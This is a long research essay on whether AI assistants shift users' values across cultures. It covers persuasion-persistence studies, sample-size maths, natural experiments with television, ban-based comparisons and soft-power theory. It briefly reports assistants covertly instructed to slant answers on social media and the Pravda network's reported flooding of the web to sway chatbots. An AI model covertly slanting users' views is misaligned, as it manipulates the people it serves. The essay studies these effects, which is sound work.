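Research on political persuasion has followed people for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for about nine minutes with models instructed to persuade them. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of the original, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer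 detectable.

Together, these results suggest that an effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% would remain after five months. This inference is rough because the two studies differ in other ways, but it suggests that a single follow-up after a month is a poor guide to how much remains after a year.

Small samples make it hard to judge whether effects fade. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) includes a British experiment with 554 people in five groups. Two weeks later, the conversations had no significant effect on how participants saw refugees. Support for refugees and related policies was slightly higher after a role-playing conversation, but only in an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons.

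Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment without AI in which a 30-minute exercise still had detectable effects on people's values four weeks later. But that exercise deliberately promoted particular values, unlike an ordinary request for advice.

Repeated use could have a bigger effect than one conversation. The best evidence on this is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), whose main field experiment found little effect. In a pilot in July 2026, the researchers randomly gave 4,423 people one of two versions of an assistant. When social media came up, the first version argued that it is good for mental health and the second gave a balanced account. While these instructions were active, people using the first version had attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media. The difference was between 0.06 and 0.08 in the later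 weekly surveys, and 0.03, no longer significant, nine weeks after the instructions ended.

Because the comparison group also used an assistant, the pilot measures the effect of the slant, not of using AI. The researchers did not register the pilot's design in advance, but it followed far more people for far longer than the experiments on values did. Its results suggest that a tester should plan for lasting effects well below a d of 0.1, unless continued use keeps renewing them.

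### How many people an experiment needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment that compares two groups needs about

n = 16 / d² people per group

An experiment comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people per group to detect a difference of d standard deviations. The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. An effect of d = 0.4 requires 100 people per group, and d = 0.1 requires 1,600.

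Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find. In a simple comparison with 50 people per group, an estimate has to reach a d of about 0.39 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1, every significant estimate in the expected direction will be roughly four times the true effect or larger.

Measuring people's values before the experiment reduces the sample needed. If scores before and after correlate at r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 reduces it from 1,600 people per group to about 820. Comparing effects between countries takes more people. To detect that an assistant shifts Indonesians' values by a d of 0.1 more than Americans', a tester would need about 3,200 people in each group in each country, or about 1,600 if values are measured beforehand with the same correlation.

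### The experiment the claim needs

A direct test would recruit people outside the West, in Indonesia for example, and randomly assign them to use a default assistant, a locally adapted version of the same model, or no AI. Comparing the default group with the no-AI group would show the total effect of using the assistant, and comparing it with the adapted group would show how much of that effect depends on the values in the answers.

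No published experiment appears to combine all of these features with repeated use and a follow-up after months.

| Experiment | Assistant | Comparison group | Outcome | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Default suggestions | No AI | Writing | Same session |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Told to take a side | No AI | Attitudes | Short term |
| Teng and colleagues | Told to shift ratings | Chat about something else | Moral judgments | Two weeks |
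| Rahman and colleagues | Told not to recommend anything | AI text | Value priorities | Next task |
| Jiang and colleagues | Told to disagree | AI text | Opinions | Same session |
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (pilot) | Told to take a side | Balanced assistant | Attitudes | Nine weeks after the slant ended |

Parts of the design have already worked in several countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran live chatbot conversations in ten countries. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment on learning in India, Singapore and the United States, with a follow-up after a week. The chatbot group's results faded significantly in India, but the American results showed no consistent effect. A tester therefore can't assume that an effect found in Americans will appear elsewhere.

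The comparison is only useful if the two assistants give different advice. To check this before recruiting participants, the tester should have residents score both assistants' answers to the same dilemmas. The adapted version should match the default in speed, fluency and accuracy, or participants may trust one more for reasons unrelated to values.

Participants also need enough exposure to the assistant. A rough estimate from usage data is that an average user asks for personal guidance once every three weeks, which would be only four times in a 12-week experiment. Asking everyone to think through one real problem a week, with the assistant or without AI, would raise that to 12. That is heavier use than normal, so a fourth group could use the default assistant however they liked.

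Keeping the no-AI group away from AI is hard. If 30% of its members use a similar assistant anyway, a true effect of 0.1 will look like 0.07, and the experiment will need twice as many people to detect it. Recruiting people who have never used a chatbot, and promising them free access afterwards, should reduce this problem. The tester should still ask everyone which assistants they used.

The main outcome should show whether people moved towards American answers in particular. For each survey item i, let L be the local average, A the American average and v the participant's answer, all in standard deviations. The score is

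s = Σ (Aᵢ − Lᵢ)(vᵢ − Lᵢ) / Σ (Aᵢ − Lᵢ)²

A participant who answers like the local average scores 0, and one who answers like the American average scores 1. If the default group ends up 0.02 above the no-AI group, it has moved 2% of the way from the local average to the American one. The tester should calculate the same score for Sweden and Japan, because a general shift towards the answers of rich countries would also raise the American score. The survey should come from a research team that participants don't associate with the assistant, and it should also ask what participants did about their last family disagreement.

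Follow-up surveys after the last week of use, six months later and a year later would show how much of any change remains. The analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped using the assistant. Otherwise, if Indonesians who dislike the default advice stop using the assistant, those who remain will look more American even if nobody's values changed. People who never answer the final survey are a bigger problem. Detecting an effect of d = 0.1 takes three groups of 1,600, or 4,800 people, so if 30% don't answer that survey, the experiment has to start with about 6,900.

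If the default group moves towards American answers and the adapted group does not, the values in the default assistant's answers are probably the cause. If both groups move equally, the cause may be something the two assistants share, such as a private place to think through a problem away from the family, and adapting the advice would not prevent the change. If neither group differs from the no-AI group, the experiment has ruled out an effect much larger than d = 0.1 for that amount of use, but it could still miss a smaller effect that accumulates over years.

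## Estimating effects on whole societies over years

A ten-minute conversation can change what someone says about family duty that afternoon, but a society's norms change over years, as people raise children, argue with relatives and copy their neighbours. Researchers can't run a ten-year experiment on a country, but they can work out how small effects would add up and look for places that got access to a medium earlier than others for reasons unrelated to people's values.

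### How small effects add up

Suppose that each week of using an assistant shifts a person's values by e standard deviations, and that a share r of the total shift survives to the next week. After n weeks the total is

e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

which approaches e / (1 − r). With e = 0.05, the results are:

| Share surviving each week (r) | Eventual total | Weeks to reach 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 4 |
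| 0.8 | 0.25 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 5.00 | 230 |

Doubling the weekly effect doubles the total, while raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five. A forecast therefore depends more on how long an effect lasts than on its initial size.

The last row is absurd, because five standard deviations is about five times the gap between Indonesians and Americans on making their parents proud. The formula has no ceiling, but an assistant is unlikely to pull people past its own position. In a more realistic version, each week's use closes a share k of the distance that remains. If the starting distance is G, the total approaches

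kG / (1 − r(1 − k))

With G = 1 and k = 0.05, this gives 0.10 when r is 0.5, 0.34 when r is 0.9, and 0.84 when r is 0.99.

Nobody knows r for family values. Rahman and colleagues could not detect a shift by the next task, while Teng and colleagues reported one after two weeks. Experiments on political persuasion followed people for longer, but they imply very different values of r. If about 40% of an effect remains after a month, r is about 0.8 and the eventual total is 0.25. If 15% remains after five to ten months, r is between 0.92 and 0.96, and the total is between 0.6 and 1.2. No single r fits an effect that fades quickly at first and then slowly, so a tester with several follow-ups can instead add up the shares of the effect that remain after one week, two weeks and so on.

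How long an effect lasts also depends on the outcome. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomly gave patients access to a health chatbot. In the months after the experiment, these patients were still having more diagnostic tests (by 1.6 percentage points), but the reduction in their prescriptions had faded. Differences in how their doctors practised disappeared as soon as the experiment ended.

The weekly model also assumes weekly exposure. If the average user asks for personal guidance once every three weeks, a shift of 0.05 per conversation and an r of 0.9 produce a peak of 0.18 instead of 0.5.

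People who don't use an assistant can still pick up norms from those who do. Let u be the share of people who use one, d the direct effect on them, and m the fraction of the society's average shift that each person copies. The average shift is ud / (1 − m). With u = 0.2 and d = 0.1, it is 0.02 without copying and 0.04 if m is 0.5. An experiment that randomises scattered individuals misses this copying, which is one reason to compare whole towns or countries.

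### What television changed in Brazil, India and East Germany

Researchers who study television also face the problem that people choose what they watch. Some got around this by finding places where a signal did or didn't arrive for reasons that had little to do with the viewers.

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) studied Rede Globo, the network that made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas. Its signal reached different areas in different years, partly because governments gave broadcasting licences to political allies. The programmes were Brazilian, but the families in them were much smaller than the viewers' own. In 115 soap operas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. At 1970 birth rates, a Brazilian woman would have had nearly six children on average.

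The team compared 3,475 areas using census data from 1970 to 1991 and looked at individual women's births year by year. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the figures from the published version. Globo coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. Births fell only after the signal arrived, which makes it less likely that Globo was expanding into areas where families were already shrinking. But the signal accounts for only about 7% of the overall fall in fertility.

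Two other results suggest that the stories mattered, and not just owning a television. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name their children after characters in that year's soap operas. And when a rival network, SBT, arrived with programmes imported from Mexico and the United States, fertility did not change significantly. The SBT result is weak evidence against the claim about AI, because the imported programmes seem to have had no effect, but an effect that isn't significant may still exist. A better test is whether the two networks' effects differed from each other.

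Robert Jensen and Emily Oster surveyed 180 villages in rural India between 2001 and 2003, and 21 of them got cable television in that time. They found that cable increased women's reported autonomy and reduced fertility, son preference and acceptance of domestic violence. Many of the most popular programmes were Indian soap operas about city families, so villagers were largely seeing the norms of urban India. The result depends on those 21 villages, and a new road or clinic that reached several of them in the same years could have produced a similar pattern. *The Power of TV*, a page from 3ie, which supports evaluations of development projects, lists a completed replication by Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones that a tester should read before relying on the Indian figures.

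East Germans watched television from another state, West Germany, though in their own language. Hills and distance kept the broadcasts out of most of the Dresden district. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used a survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans from the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the seven other districts surveyed.

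People who watched West German television supported the East German government about as much as people who didn't. But people who dislike a government may be keener to watch foreign television, which could hide an effect. Kern and Hainmueller therefore divided the difference in support between districts by the difference in the share who watched. This estimates the effect on people who watched only because they could get the signal. After controlling for background, they found that West German television raised support for the East German government by about 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

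By the published counts, that is about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, in a population where most people with the signal watched every day. The best-supported explanation is that West German television entertained people, which made them more satisfied with their free time and so perhaps with life in the East. Dresden is a single district, so anything else peculiar to it could also explain the result, although Kern and Hainmueller found nothing unusual in its social conditions or its 1946 vote.

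Later studies looked at whether the effects lasted after reunification in 1990. *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (Bursztyn and Cantoni) found that East Germans who had been able to watch West German television spent more on the kinds of goods it had advertised. Spending on these goods was 1.5% higher for each extra minute of daily advertising in the 1980s. The difference had disappeared by 1998. The effect may have faded, or people in Dresden may have caught up, since everyone in the East could watch West German television from 1990.

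Television's effects on beliefs seem to have lasted longer than its effects on shopping habits. Hennighausen (2012), in *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs*, found that West German television made East Germans more inclined to think that effort, rather than luck, determines success. The difference between areas with and without the broadcasts lasted for up to ten years after reunification, although the catching up seen in shopping habits should have narrowed it too.

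### Comparing places with and without AI

The usual method for such comparisons is **difference-in-differences**, which subtracts the change in a place without new access from the change in a place with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gives everyone a free subscription to an assistant. Average individualism rises from 2.60 to 2.75 on a five-point scale there, and from 2.80 to 2.88 in a neighbouring country without the offer. The estimate is

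(2.75 − 2.60) − (2.88 − 2.80) = 0.07

This is the effect of the offer only if several things are true:

- Without the offer, the first country would also have risen by 0.08. Researchers call this **parallel trends**. They can't observe it directly, but they can check whether the two countries moved together in earlier surveys.
- People in the first country did not change their behaviour in advance because they knew the offer was coming.
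- The offer did not affect the neighbour, for example through shared accounts or shared media.
- Nothing else that affects values changed in only one of the countries.
- The surveys reached the same kinds of people, with the same questions, both times.

The existing studies below use breaks in AI access, but they measure text or work output rather than values. The closest model for a study of values is *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023 the petition website Change.org fully launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada, eleven weeks before Australia got it. The team collected 1.5 million petitions and confirmed that the four countries had followed parallel trends before the launch.

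Access to the tool made the typical petition 49% longer, an increase of 54 words. Petitions also became more alike, with their average cosine similarity rising by 0.056 from 0.240. But they were no more likely to attract signatures or comments. The method measures the effect of having the tool available, whether or not people used it. The team estimated that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries with access.

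The study covered thousands of petitions but only four countries, so an event in Australia alone, such as the national referendum held twelve days into the comparison, could have looked like an effect of AI. Corpus and colleagues guarded against this by adding New Zealand and India as comparison countries, which gave similar results. Other researchers could reuse the petitions to study values by coding whether the writers appeal to personal rights or to duties towards a community, though this would measure what people write rather than what they believe.

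Several other breaks in access could work for values:

| Break in access | Whom to compare | What is most likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A national ban, or the end of one | The country and neighbours with similar past trends | People evade the ban or switch to another assistant |
| Free subscriptions in one country | That country and similar ones, or people just inside and outside an age limit | Most of those who take up the offer already used the free version |
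| Schools that get access in different years | Pupils with access and pupils still waiting for it | Richer or keener schools go first, and pupils use their own phones |
| An assistant starts to work well in a new language | Its speakers and speakers of other languages in the same country | Quality improves gradually, and bilingual people already use English |

The last comparison has the advantage that an election or a recession affects speakers of both languages. It works best where few people are bilingual.

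When schools or regions get access to an AI assistant one after another, a tester should compare them only with places that don't have it yet. Suppose access raises individualism by 0.02 a year, and school A gets it in the first year and school B in the second. During the second year, individualism rises by 0.02 in both schools, so comparing B with A gives an estimated effect of zero.

Many people who get access won't use the assistant much, which weakens the comparison. If a free subscription raises the share of regular users by only 10 percentage points, the tester has to divide the difference between the countries by 0.1 to get the effect per new user, as Kern and Hainmueller did with viewers. Dividing by 0.1 also makes the margin of error ten times as large.

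### Leaky bans and other new technologies

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used public records from the coding site GitHub to compare the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria and France. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Other measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did the output of programmers who listed no organisation.

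During the recovery, people were looking for ways around the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that search interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, averaged 20.6 points higher in Italy over the working week on Google's relative scale. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers may have lost output because they were busy getting around the ban. A ban can therefore have effects that don't come from losing the assistant.

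If a share c of users evades a ban, the estimate shrinks to (1 − c) times the true effect. *Beyond Code* (2025) reduces this problem by looking only at the first week, and estimates that productivity among Italian users fell by 8.7%. A week is long enough to measure a change in coding output, which can fall on the day the tool disappears, but values take longer to change.

Under the accumulation model, the effect of a short ban would be hard to detect. With e = 0.05 and r = 0.9, long-term users have shifted by 0.5, and four weeks without the assistant would reduce that to 0.33. If a tenth of adults are users and 40% of them evade the ban, the national average changes by about 0.01. A difference-in-differences study would need simple random samples of roughly 300,000 people in each country, both before and during the ban, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

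A ban that has lasted for years would have a larger effect, but such bans often end alongside other political changes. People can also replace a banned assistant with a similar one. Those who switch from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, for example, would still be exposed to much the same values on family and sexual morality.

Phones and social media often spread at the same time as AI and could push values in the same direction, so their effect could be mistaken for AI's. If cheap mobile data arrived in the first invented country in the same year as the free subscriptions and raised individualism by 0.05, only 0.02 of the estimated 0.07 would be due to AI.

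The television studies suggest two checks. La Ferrara and colleagues compared Globo with another network, which helped separate the effect of its soap operas from that of television in general. For AI, a tester could compare places that got a default assistant with places that got a locally adapted one. Bursztyn and Cantoni compared heavily and lightly advertised goods. A tester could similarly rank topics by how far the assistant's advice is from local opinion. If AI is responsible, opinion should move most on the topics with the largest gaps and hardly at all where the advice already matches. This check fails if social media carries the same norms on the same topics, so the tester should measure that content too.

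### AI's words in human speech

Words are easier to trace than values. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Unscripted speech is useful because people can't paste a chatbot's text into it.

ChatGPT was released almost everywhere at once, so the team compared words instead of countries. For each word ChatGPT favours, they built a **synthetic control**, a mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the favoured word's trend before the release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common.

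An experiment with 496 native English speakers shows that such copying can happen. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the word the chatbot had used 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

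The podcasts also show that an influence can reverse. Use of "delve" declined from mid-2024, and in science and technology podcasts it fell to 15% below its synthetic control. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI. But OpenAI's newer models use the word less than people do, so speakers may instead have kept copying ChatGPT.

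This evidence covers only English, as does *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which tracks 34 AI-associated words in popular American podcasts. Neither study compares countries, and words such as "meticulous" don't reveal a speaker's values, such as their view of marriage. A tester could adapt the method by tracking phrases that express a norm, such as the Indonesian equivalents of "set boundaries" and "toxic relationship", in Indonesian podcasts, and comparing them with self-help phrases that assistants rarely use. Without that comparison, a rise could simply reflect growing interest in therapy.

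### Reinterpretation and backlash

All these designs measure what people do after they encounter a foreign norm, but audience researchers also study how people interpret it. Brian Larkin's work in northern Nigeria, which Barkin draws on, is a well-known example. Hausa viewers of Indian films saw conflicts between love and arranged marriage that resembled their own, in families that seemed more familiar than Hollywood's. Local writers then reworked these themes in popular Hausa romances. The films influenced a debate that Hausa people conducted in their own terms, and nobody could have predicted the direction of that influence by measuring the values in the films.

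Users can do the same with advice. An Indonesian who is told to set a boundary might ask an uncle to raise the matter with their parents, which respects the family hierarchy and still gets the message across. Researchers who asked only whether people "set boundaries" would count this as adopting an American norm. To learn how users changed the advice, researchers could ask them to explain it to a relative and describe what they did next, then have local raters code the accounts.

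Audiences may also prefer local content. La Ferrara and colleagues note that Brazilians generally did not see SBT's imported programmes as realistic portraits of their society. But East Germans much preferred West German television to their own, so audiences do not favour local content when they find it dull. An assistant's advice may lack the cues that made SBT's programmes seem remote.

Foreign media can even turn people against the country it comes from. Kern and Hainmueller estimated that West German television slightly reduced young East Germans' attachment to West Germany, although the effect was not quite statistically significant. Bursztyn and Cantoni cite a study in which Croatians who could receive Serbian radio became more likely to vote for extreme nationalist parties.

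As in an experiment, a backlash may not show up in the average. If half of a population moves 0.2 standard deviations towards the assistant's values and the other half moves 0.2 away, the average stays the same and the variance rises by only 4%, provided that the direction people move is unrelated to their starting views. Detecting that rise would take about 20,000 people in each of two surveys. A panel is more informative because it can show whether the people who moved away were, for example, more religious or had argued with the chatbot.

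## Judging whether adopted norms give a state influence

People often adopt a country's habits without helping its government. If ten years of using AI assistants made Indonesians more individualist, calling that American soft power would still require separate evidence that Indonesia had become more likely to do something the US government wants.

### How attraction becomes power

The political scientist Joseph Nye, who coined the term "soft power", distinguished a country's resources from the outcomes it gets. His *Soft Power and Higher Education* lists three resources: a country's culture, where others find it attractive; its political values, when it lives up to them; and its foreign policies, when others see them as legitimate. A country's resources become power when other countries admire them enough to want the same outcomes it does.

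Nye (2004) accepts that being imitated doesn't always help a country. In the 1980s, foreign companies copied Japan's admired manufacturing methods, and Japanese firms lost market power as a result. Something similar may already have happened with AI. In the column that Marginal Revolution excerpted, Cowen thinks it highly likely that DeepSeek's makers trained it on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, imitating American AI helped China produce a strong competitor to it.

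Nye also describes when attraction is more likely to pay off:

- Popular culture produces more soft power between fairly similar cultures. American-looking advice should therefore win the United States less in Indonesia than in Canada, although Indonesia is where it would change more.
- Foreign opinion matters more where power is dispersed. In 2003, American policies were so unpopular in Turkey that its government could not let US troops cross the country. Authoritarian Uzbekistan could provide bases far more easily.
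- Attraction helps more with broad "milieu goals", such as promoting democracy and open markets, than with specific ones, such as protecting an ally.

The claim that AI assistants give the United States influence is most plausible for milieu goals, which concern conditions in the wider world, because these don't require anyone to like the United States more. If individualist advice about marriage made people more supportive of free elections, a US government that wanted more democracies would benefit even if no user knew where the advice came from. But a tester would have to show that changes in views on marriage carry over into views on elections.

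The government also has to want the change. Cowen expects AI to make the rest of the world "a bit more 'woke'", which one American administration might welcome and the next oppose. A tester should list the state's aims from its published policies before measuring anything.

### Attraction or interest?

According to Nye, American music and films became more popular in Britain, France and Germany over two decades in which support for American policies fell. In *In Search of Soft Power*, Goldsmith and Horiuchi (2012) ask whether this pattern supports or contradicts his theory of soft power. They argue that the theory is hard to test in its original form because Nye doesn't specify how affection for a culture turns into a government's decision. In their version, a country's culture matters only through what people abroad think of its current foreign policy, because that opinion is what their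 leaders respond to.

They tested this version with surveys taken in 58 countries between mid-2002 and May 2003, which asked whether American foreign policy had a good or bad effect on the respondent's own country. They compared the answers with three things each government did in 2003. The table compares countries one standard deviation below and above the average opinion, holding trade, aid, alliances and other factors constant.

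| Decision | Lower opinion | Higher opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Brought into force an agreement shielding Americans from the International Criminal Court | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of important UN votes that matched the American vote | 47.5% | 55.8% |

Opinion had by far the largest effect on decisions about sending troops to Iraq, the issue the public cared about most. The size of that effect is doubtful because only 22 of the 58 countries sent troops, and a model with eleven control variables can fit chance patterns in so few cases. Without the controls, the published coefficients imply that the chance of sending troops rose from about 20% to 57%, which is still a large effect. Governments that planned to join the war might also have promoted American policy to their publics first. When Goldsmith and Horiuchi used only surveys from before the invasion,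 the effect on troops was smaller but still significant.

If they are right, advice about marriage would help Washington in this way only if it improved people's opinion of American foreign policy, and mainly on issues that voters care about. People can admire American culture without welcoming American influence. Nye reports that in polls from 2003, people in most of the countries surveyed still admired American technology, music, films and television, while large majorities in most countries disliked America's growing influence on their own country.

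Governments also cooperate because they gain from it. In *Soft power beyond liberal democracy*, Bader and Loughlin (2026) distinguish what a state does to attract people, how audiences respond, and what those audiences or their governments then do. They find that most research on countries that side with China examines economic ties, and that little of it tests whether attraction also contributes. They consider attraction neither necessary nor sufficient for such cooperation.

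A survey experiment could help separate attraction to a country from material interest. Researchers would randomly assign people to use an AI assistant or not, then describe a trade agreement to them, varying the partner country and the number of jobs the agreement would create. If using the assistant raised support for an agreement with the United States but not for an otherwise identical one with Japan, the jobs could not explain the difference.

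### Sharp power and cultural imperialism

In 2017, researchers at the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the US Congress, popularised the term **sharp power** for authoritarian states' use of manipulation, censorship and covert pressure abroad. In a 2021 article, Nye uses the idea to discuss where attraction ends and coercion begins. The boundary depends on whether people can still choose freely, and extreme deception takes that choice away.

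The Pravda network would be an example of sharp power if its operators do flood the web with Russian propaganda to influence chatbots. The Indonesian family advice would not be, unless someone had deliberately hidden where it came from. Bader and Loughlin prefer to study how audiences receive a message without first judging whether the sender is manipulative, because nearly all persuasion involves some framing. That makes sense for measuring an effect, but a government deciding how to respond still needs to know whether anyone intended to deceive its citizens.

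In the 1970s, the American media scholar Herbert Schiller and others argued that American media drew poorer countries into an economic system that served the United States, an idea known as **cultural imperialism**. Much of the evidence concerned who exported programmes to whom. According to *The Medium Is the Hegemon* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, the United States exported about 150,000 hours of television a year around 1970, and Britain, in second place, exported about 20,000.

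Export figures show what was available to watch, but not how viewers interpreted it. Hausa audiences, for example, reinterpreted Indian films. If the thesis holds for assistants, they should increase demand for American goods and services even among people who dislike the United States, a prediction that does not follow from soft power.

### Rankings, polls and experiments

**Soft power indices** combine many indicators into one score per country. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, and the magazine Monocle published an early one in 2010. It covered 26 countries and mixed statistics with a panel's judgements. Monocle's later versions used about 50 factors, including Olympic medals and the quality of a country's architecture. Such indices mostly measure resources, so a high score does not show that a country got anything it wanted.

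Rankings also depend on what an index measures and how it weights each measure. The consultancy Brand Finance put the United States first and China second in 2026, whereas a 2021 index from the International Monetary Fund put South Korea first, China fourth and the United States seventh. Suppose that one country scores 90 for culture and 50 for policy, and another scores 65 and 70. With equal weights, the first country leads by 70 to 67.5. If culture counts for 40% and policy for 60%, the second leads by 68 to 66. AI adds a further problem, because America's score on an index that counts digital reach would rise as more foreigners used ChatGPT, even if all of them came to dislike America.

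**Opinion polls** measure attraction more directly. Nye calls them "an essential but imperfect measure" because answers depend on the wording and can change quickly. A single question about whether people like a country also combines their views of its people, films and president. Bader and Loughlin recommend asking what appeals to people and why, and combining the answers with data on respondents' contact with the country, such as how close they live to its aid projects. For AI, the equivalent contact data would be chat histories that respondents agree to share.

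**Experiments** can show that a message caused a change. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025) showed people in 19 countries real videos from the Chinese and American governments' foreign media. Stanford SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?* summarises an earlier version of the paper, which had 6,276 participants. Each person watched two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two videos about nature. They then chose between the Chinese and American political systems for their own country.

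Among those who watched nature videos, 16% preferred the Chinese system, compared with 54% of those who watched the Chinese videos. The summary also describes this as a 41% increase, which matches neither the 38-point gap nor the more than threefold rise. The Chinese videos worked partly by convincing people that China's government delivers growth and stability, but not by making it look democratic.

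The American videos raised support for the American system by only 8 points, but 84% already preferred it, so the most they could have added was 16. Each country's videos therefore persuaded roughly half of the people who didn't already prefer its system. After one video from each side, support for the Chinese system was 6 points higher than after the nature videos, but this implies that about 78% still preferred the American system.

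Participants had to watch these videos, but few people choose to watch Chinese state television. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, made the choice more realistic by building a copy of TikTok and having more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Most participants could skip any video. Their feeds contained ordinary entertainment or nature videos, and some feeds also included clips from Chinese state media or pro-China influencers.

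Each minute of influencer video people watched made them more favourable to China by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, while each minute of state media made them less favourable by about 0.05 points. The most effective influencer videos tended to show modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. The state clips that lowered opinions of China most criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power.

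In this experiment, the influencers' videos also increased support for trade and security cooperation with China and made people less likely to see China as an enemy. But neither kind of video changed how many people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings. The experiment measured these outcomes within minutes, so it does not show whether the new opinions lasted.

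### What governments are trying to do

In July 2025, a US executive order set up a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages, including chips, models and applications. It calls for the worldwide adoption of "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" to strengthen alliances and keep the United States dominant. In an action plan published the same month, the White House also asked for leading open models "founded on American values". The values discussed in the plan are mainly free speech and freedom from political bias, so the request is not evidence of a plan to export American views on marriage.

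China's 2023 rules on generative AI encourage shared platforms for public training data. That December, the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body that works with the internet regulator, released a large collection of screened Chinese text for training models. The government's 2025 plan for global AI governance promotes open-source AI and help for developing countries. Waight and colleagues showed in a retraining experiment that state-scripted text can change a model's answers, but nobody has shown that the association's collection has changed a foreign model's answers.

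Chinese companies' open models have spread quickly. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that in the first half of 2025, developers adapting an existing model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, started from Alibaba's Qwen family 39% of the time. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in March 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. These figures measure the models' reach among developers, but not what users came to believe or whether Beijing benefited.

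Many other governments want their own models. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models, Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus the following month, and Singapore funds SEA-LION. These projects mostly aim for independence and better service in local languages, which they could achieve without changing anyone's values abroad.

Exporting AI models may also give a government hard power. If a country's hospitals and ministries come to depend on American models, the US government could threaten to cut off access. That threat would work just as well if every answer the models gave reflected local values.

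### Cowen, Hollywood and digital colonialism

Cowen expects Western ways of thinking to spread even through Chinese models. He thinks China's whole service sector may eventually run on these models, as may the government and the Communist Party. But he adds that the geopolitics "have yet to play out". In Nye's terms, Cowen has described a large cultural resource and called it a victory before anyone knows what it will achieve.

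The Foundation for American Innovation is much less confident. Its essay treats AI as a new medium, like film or television, and warns that Chinese open models could set the style of what people make with it. Its main precedent is Hollywood, whose films, it argues, made American life desirable, with political goodwill following. It cites a study in which Brazilians who had more contact with American films held more positive views of American culture and political values. Unless the researchers controlled who watched, Brazilians who already liked America may have watched more of its films.

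Two of the essay's other examples fit its argument poorly. The United States tied aid for rebuilding Europe to wider distribution of American films. That is a form of payment, and Nye defines soft power as working without payment. Soviet directors studied American cinema closely and admired its success, but the Soviet Union remained a rival of the United States.

The essay proposes opening federal archives, including the 181 million items in the Library of Congress, for AI training. Chinese developers could presumably also use any material released to the public. Someone who shares Cowen's view might welcome that because it would put more American text into Chinese models, while someone who cares mainly about whose companies win would see it as helping a competitor.

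Writers on **digital colonialism** are concerned with ownership. In 2019, the researcher Michael Kwet used the term for American companies' control of software, hardware and networks in poorer countries. On this view, the gains are profit, data and dependence, whether or not users admire America. Barkin's "colonization of the mind" is a claim about values. If an Indonesian company ran an American-leaning model on its own computers, American companies would have less control, but users would still be exposed to the model's American values.

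### When a Chinese model gives American-leaning advice

Suppose an Indonesian woman asks DeepSeek about a quarrel with her parents, and it tells her to set boundaries. Survey results from Haslett and colleagues make it plausible that a Chinese model would tend to give this kind of advice. Several parties might gain from the advice, or none might.

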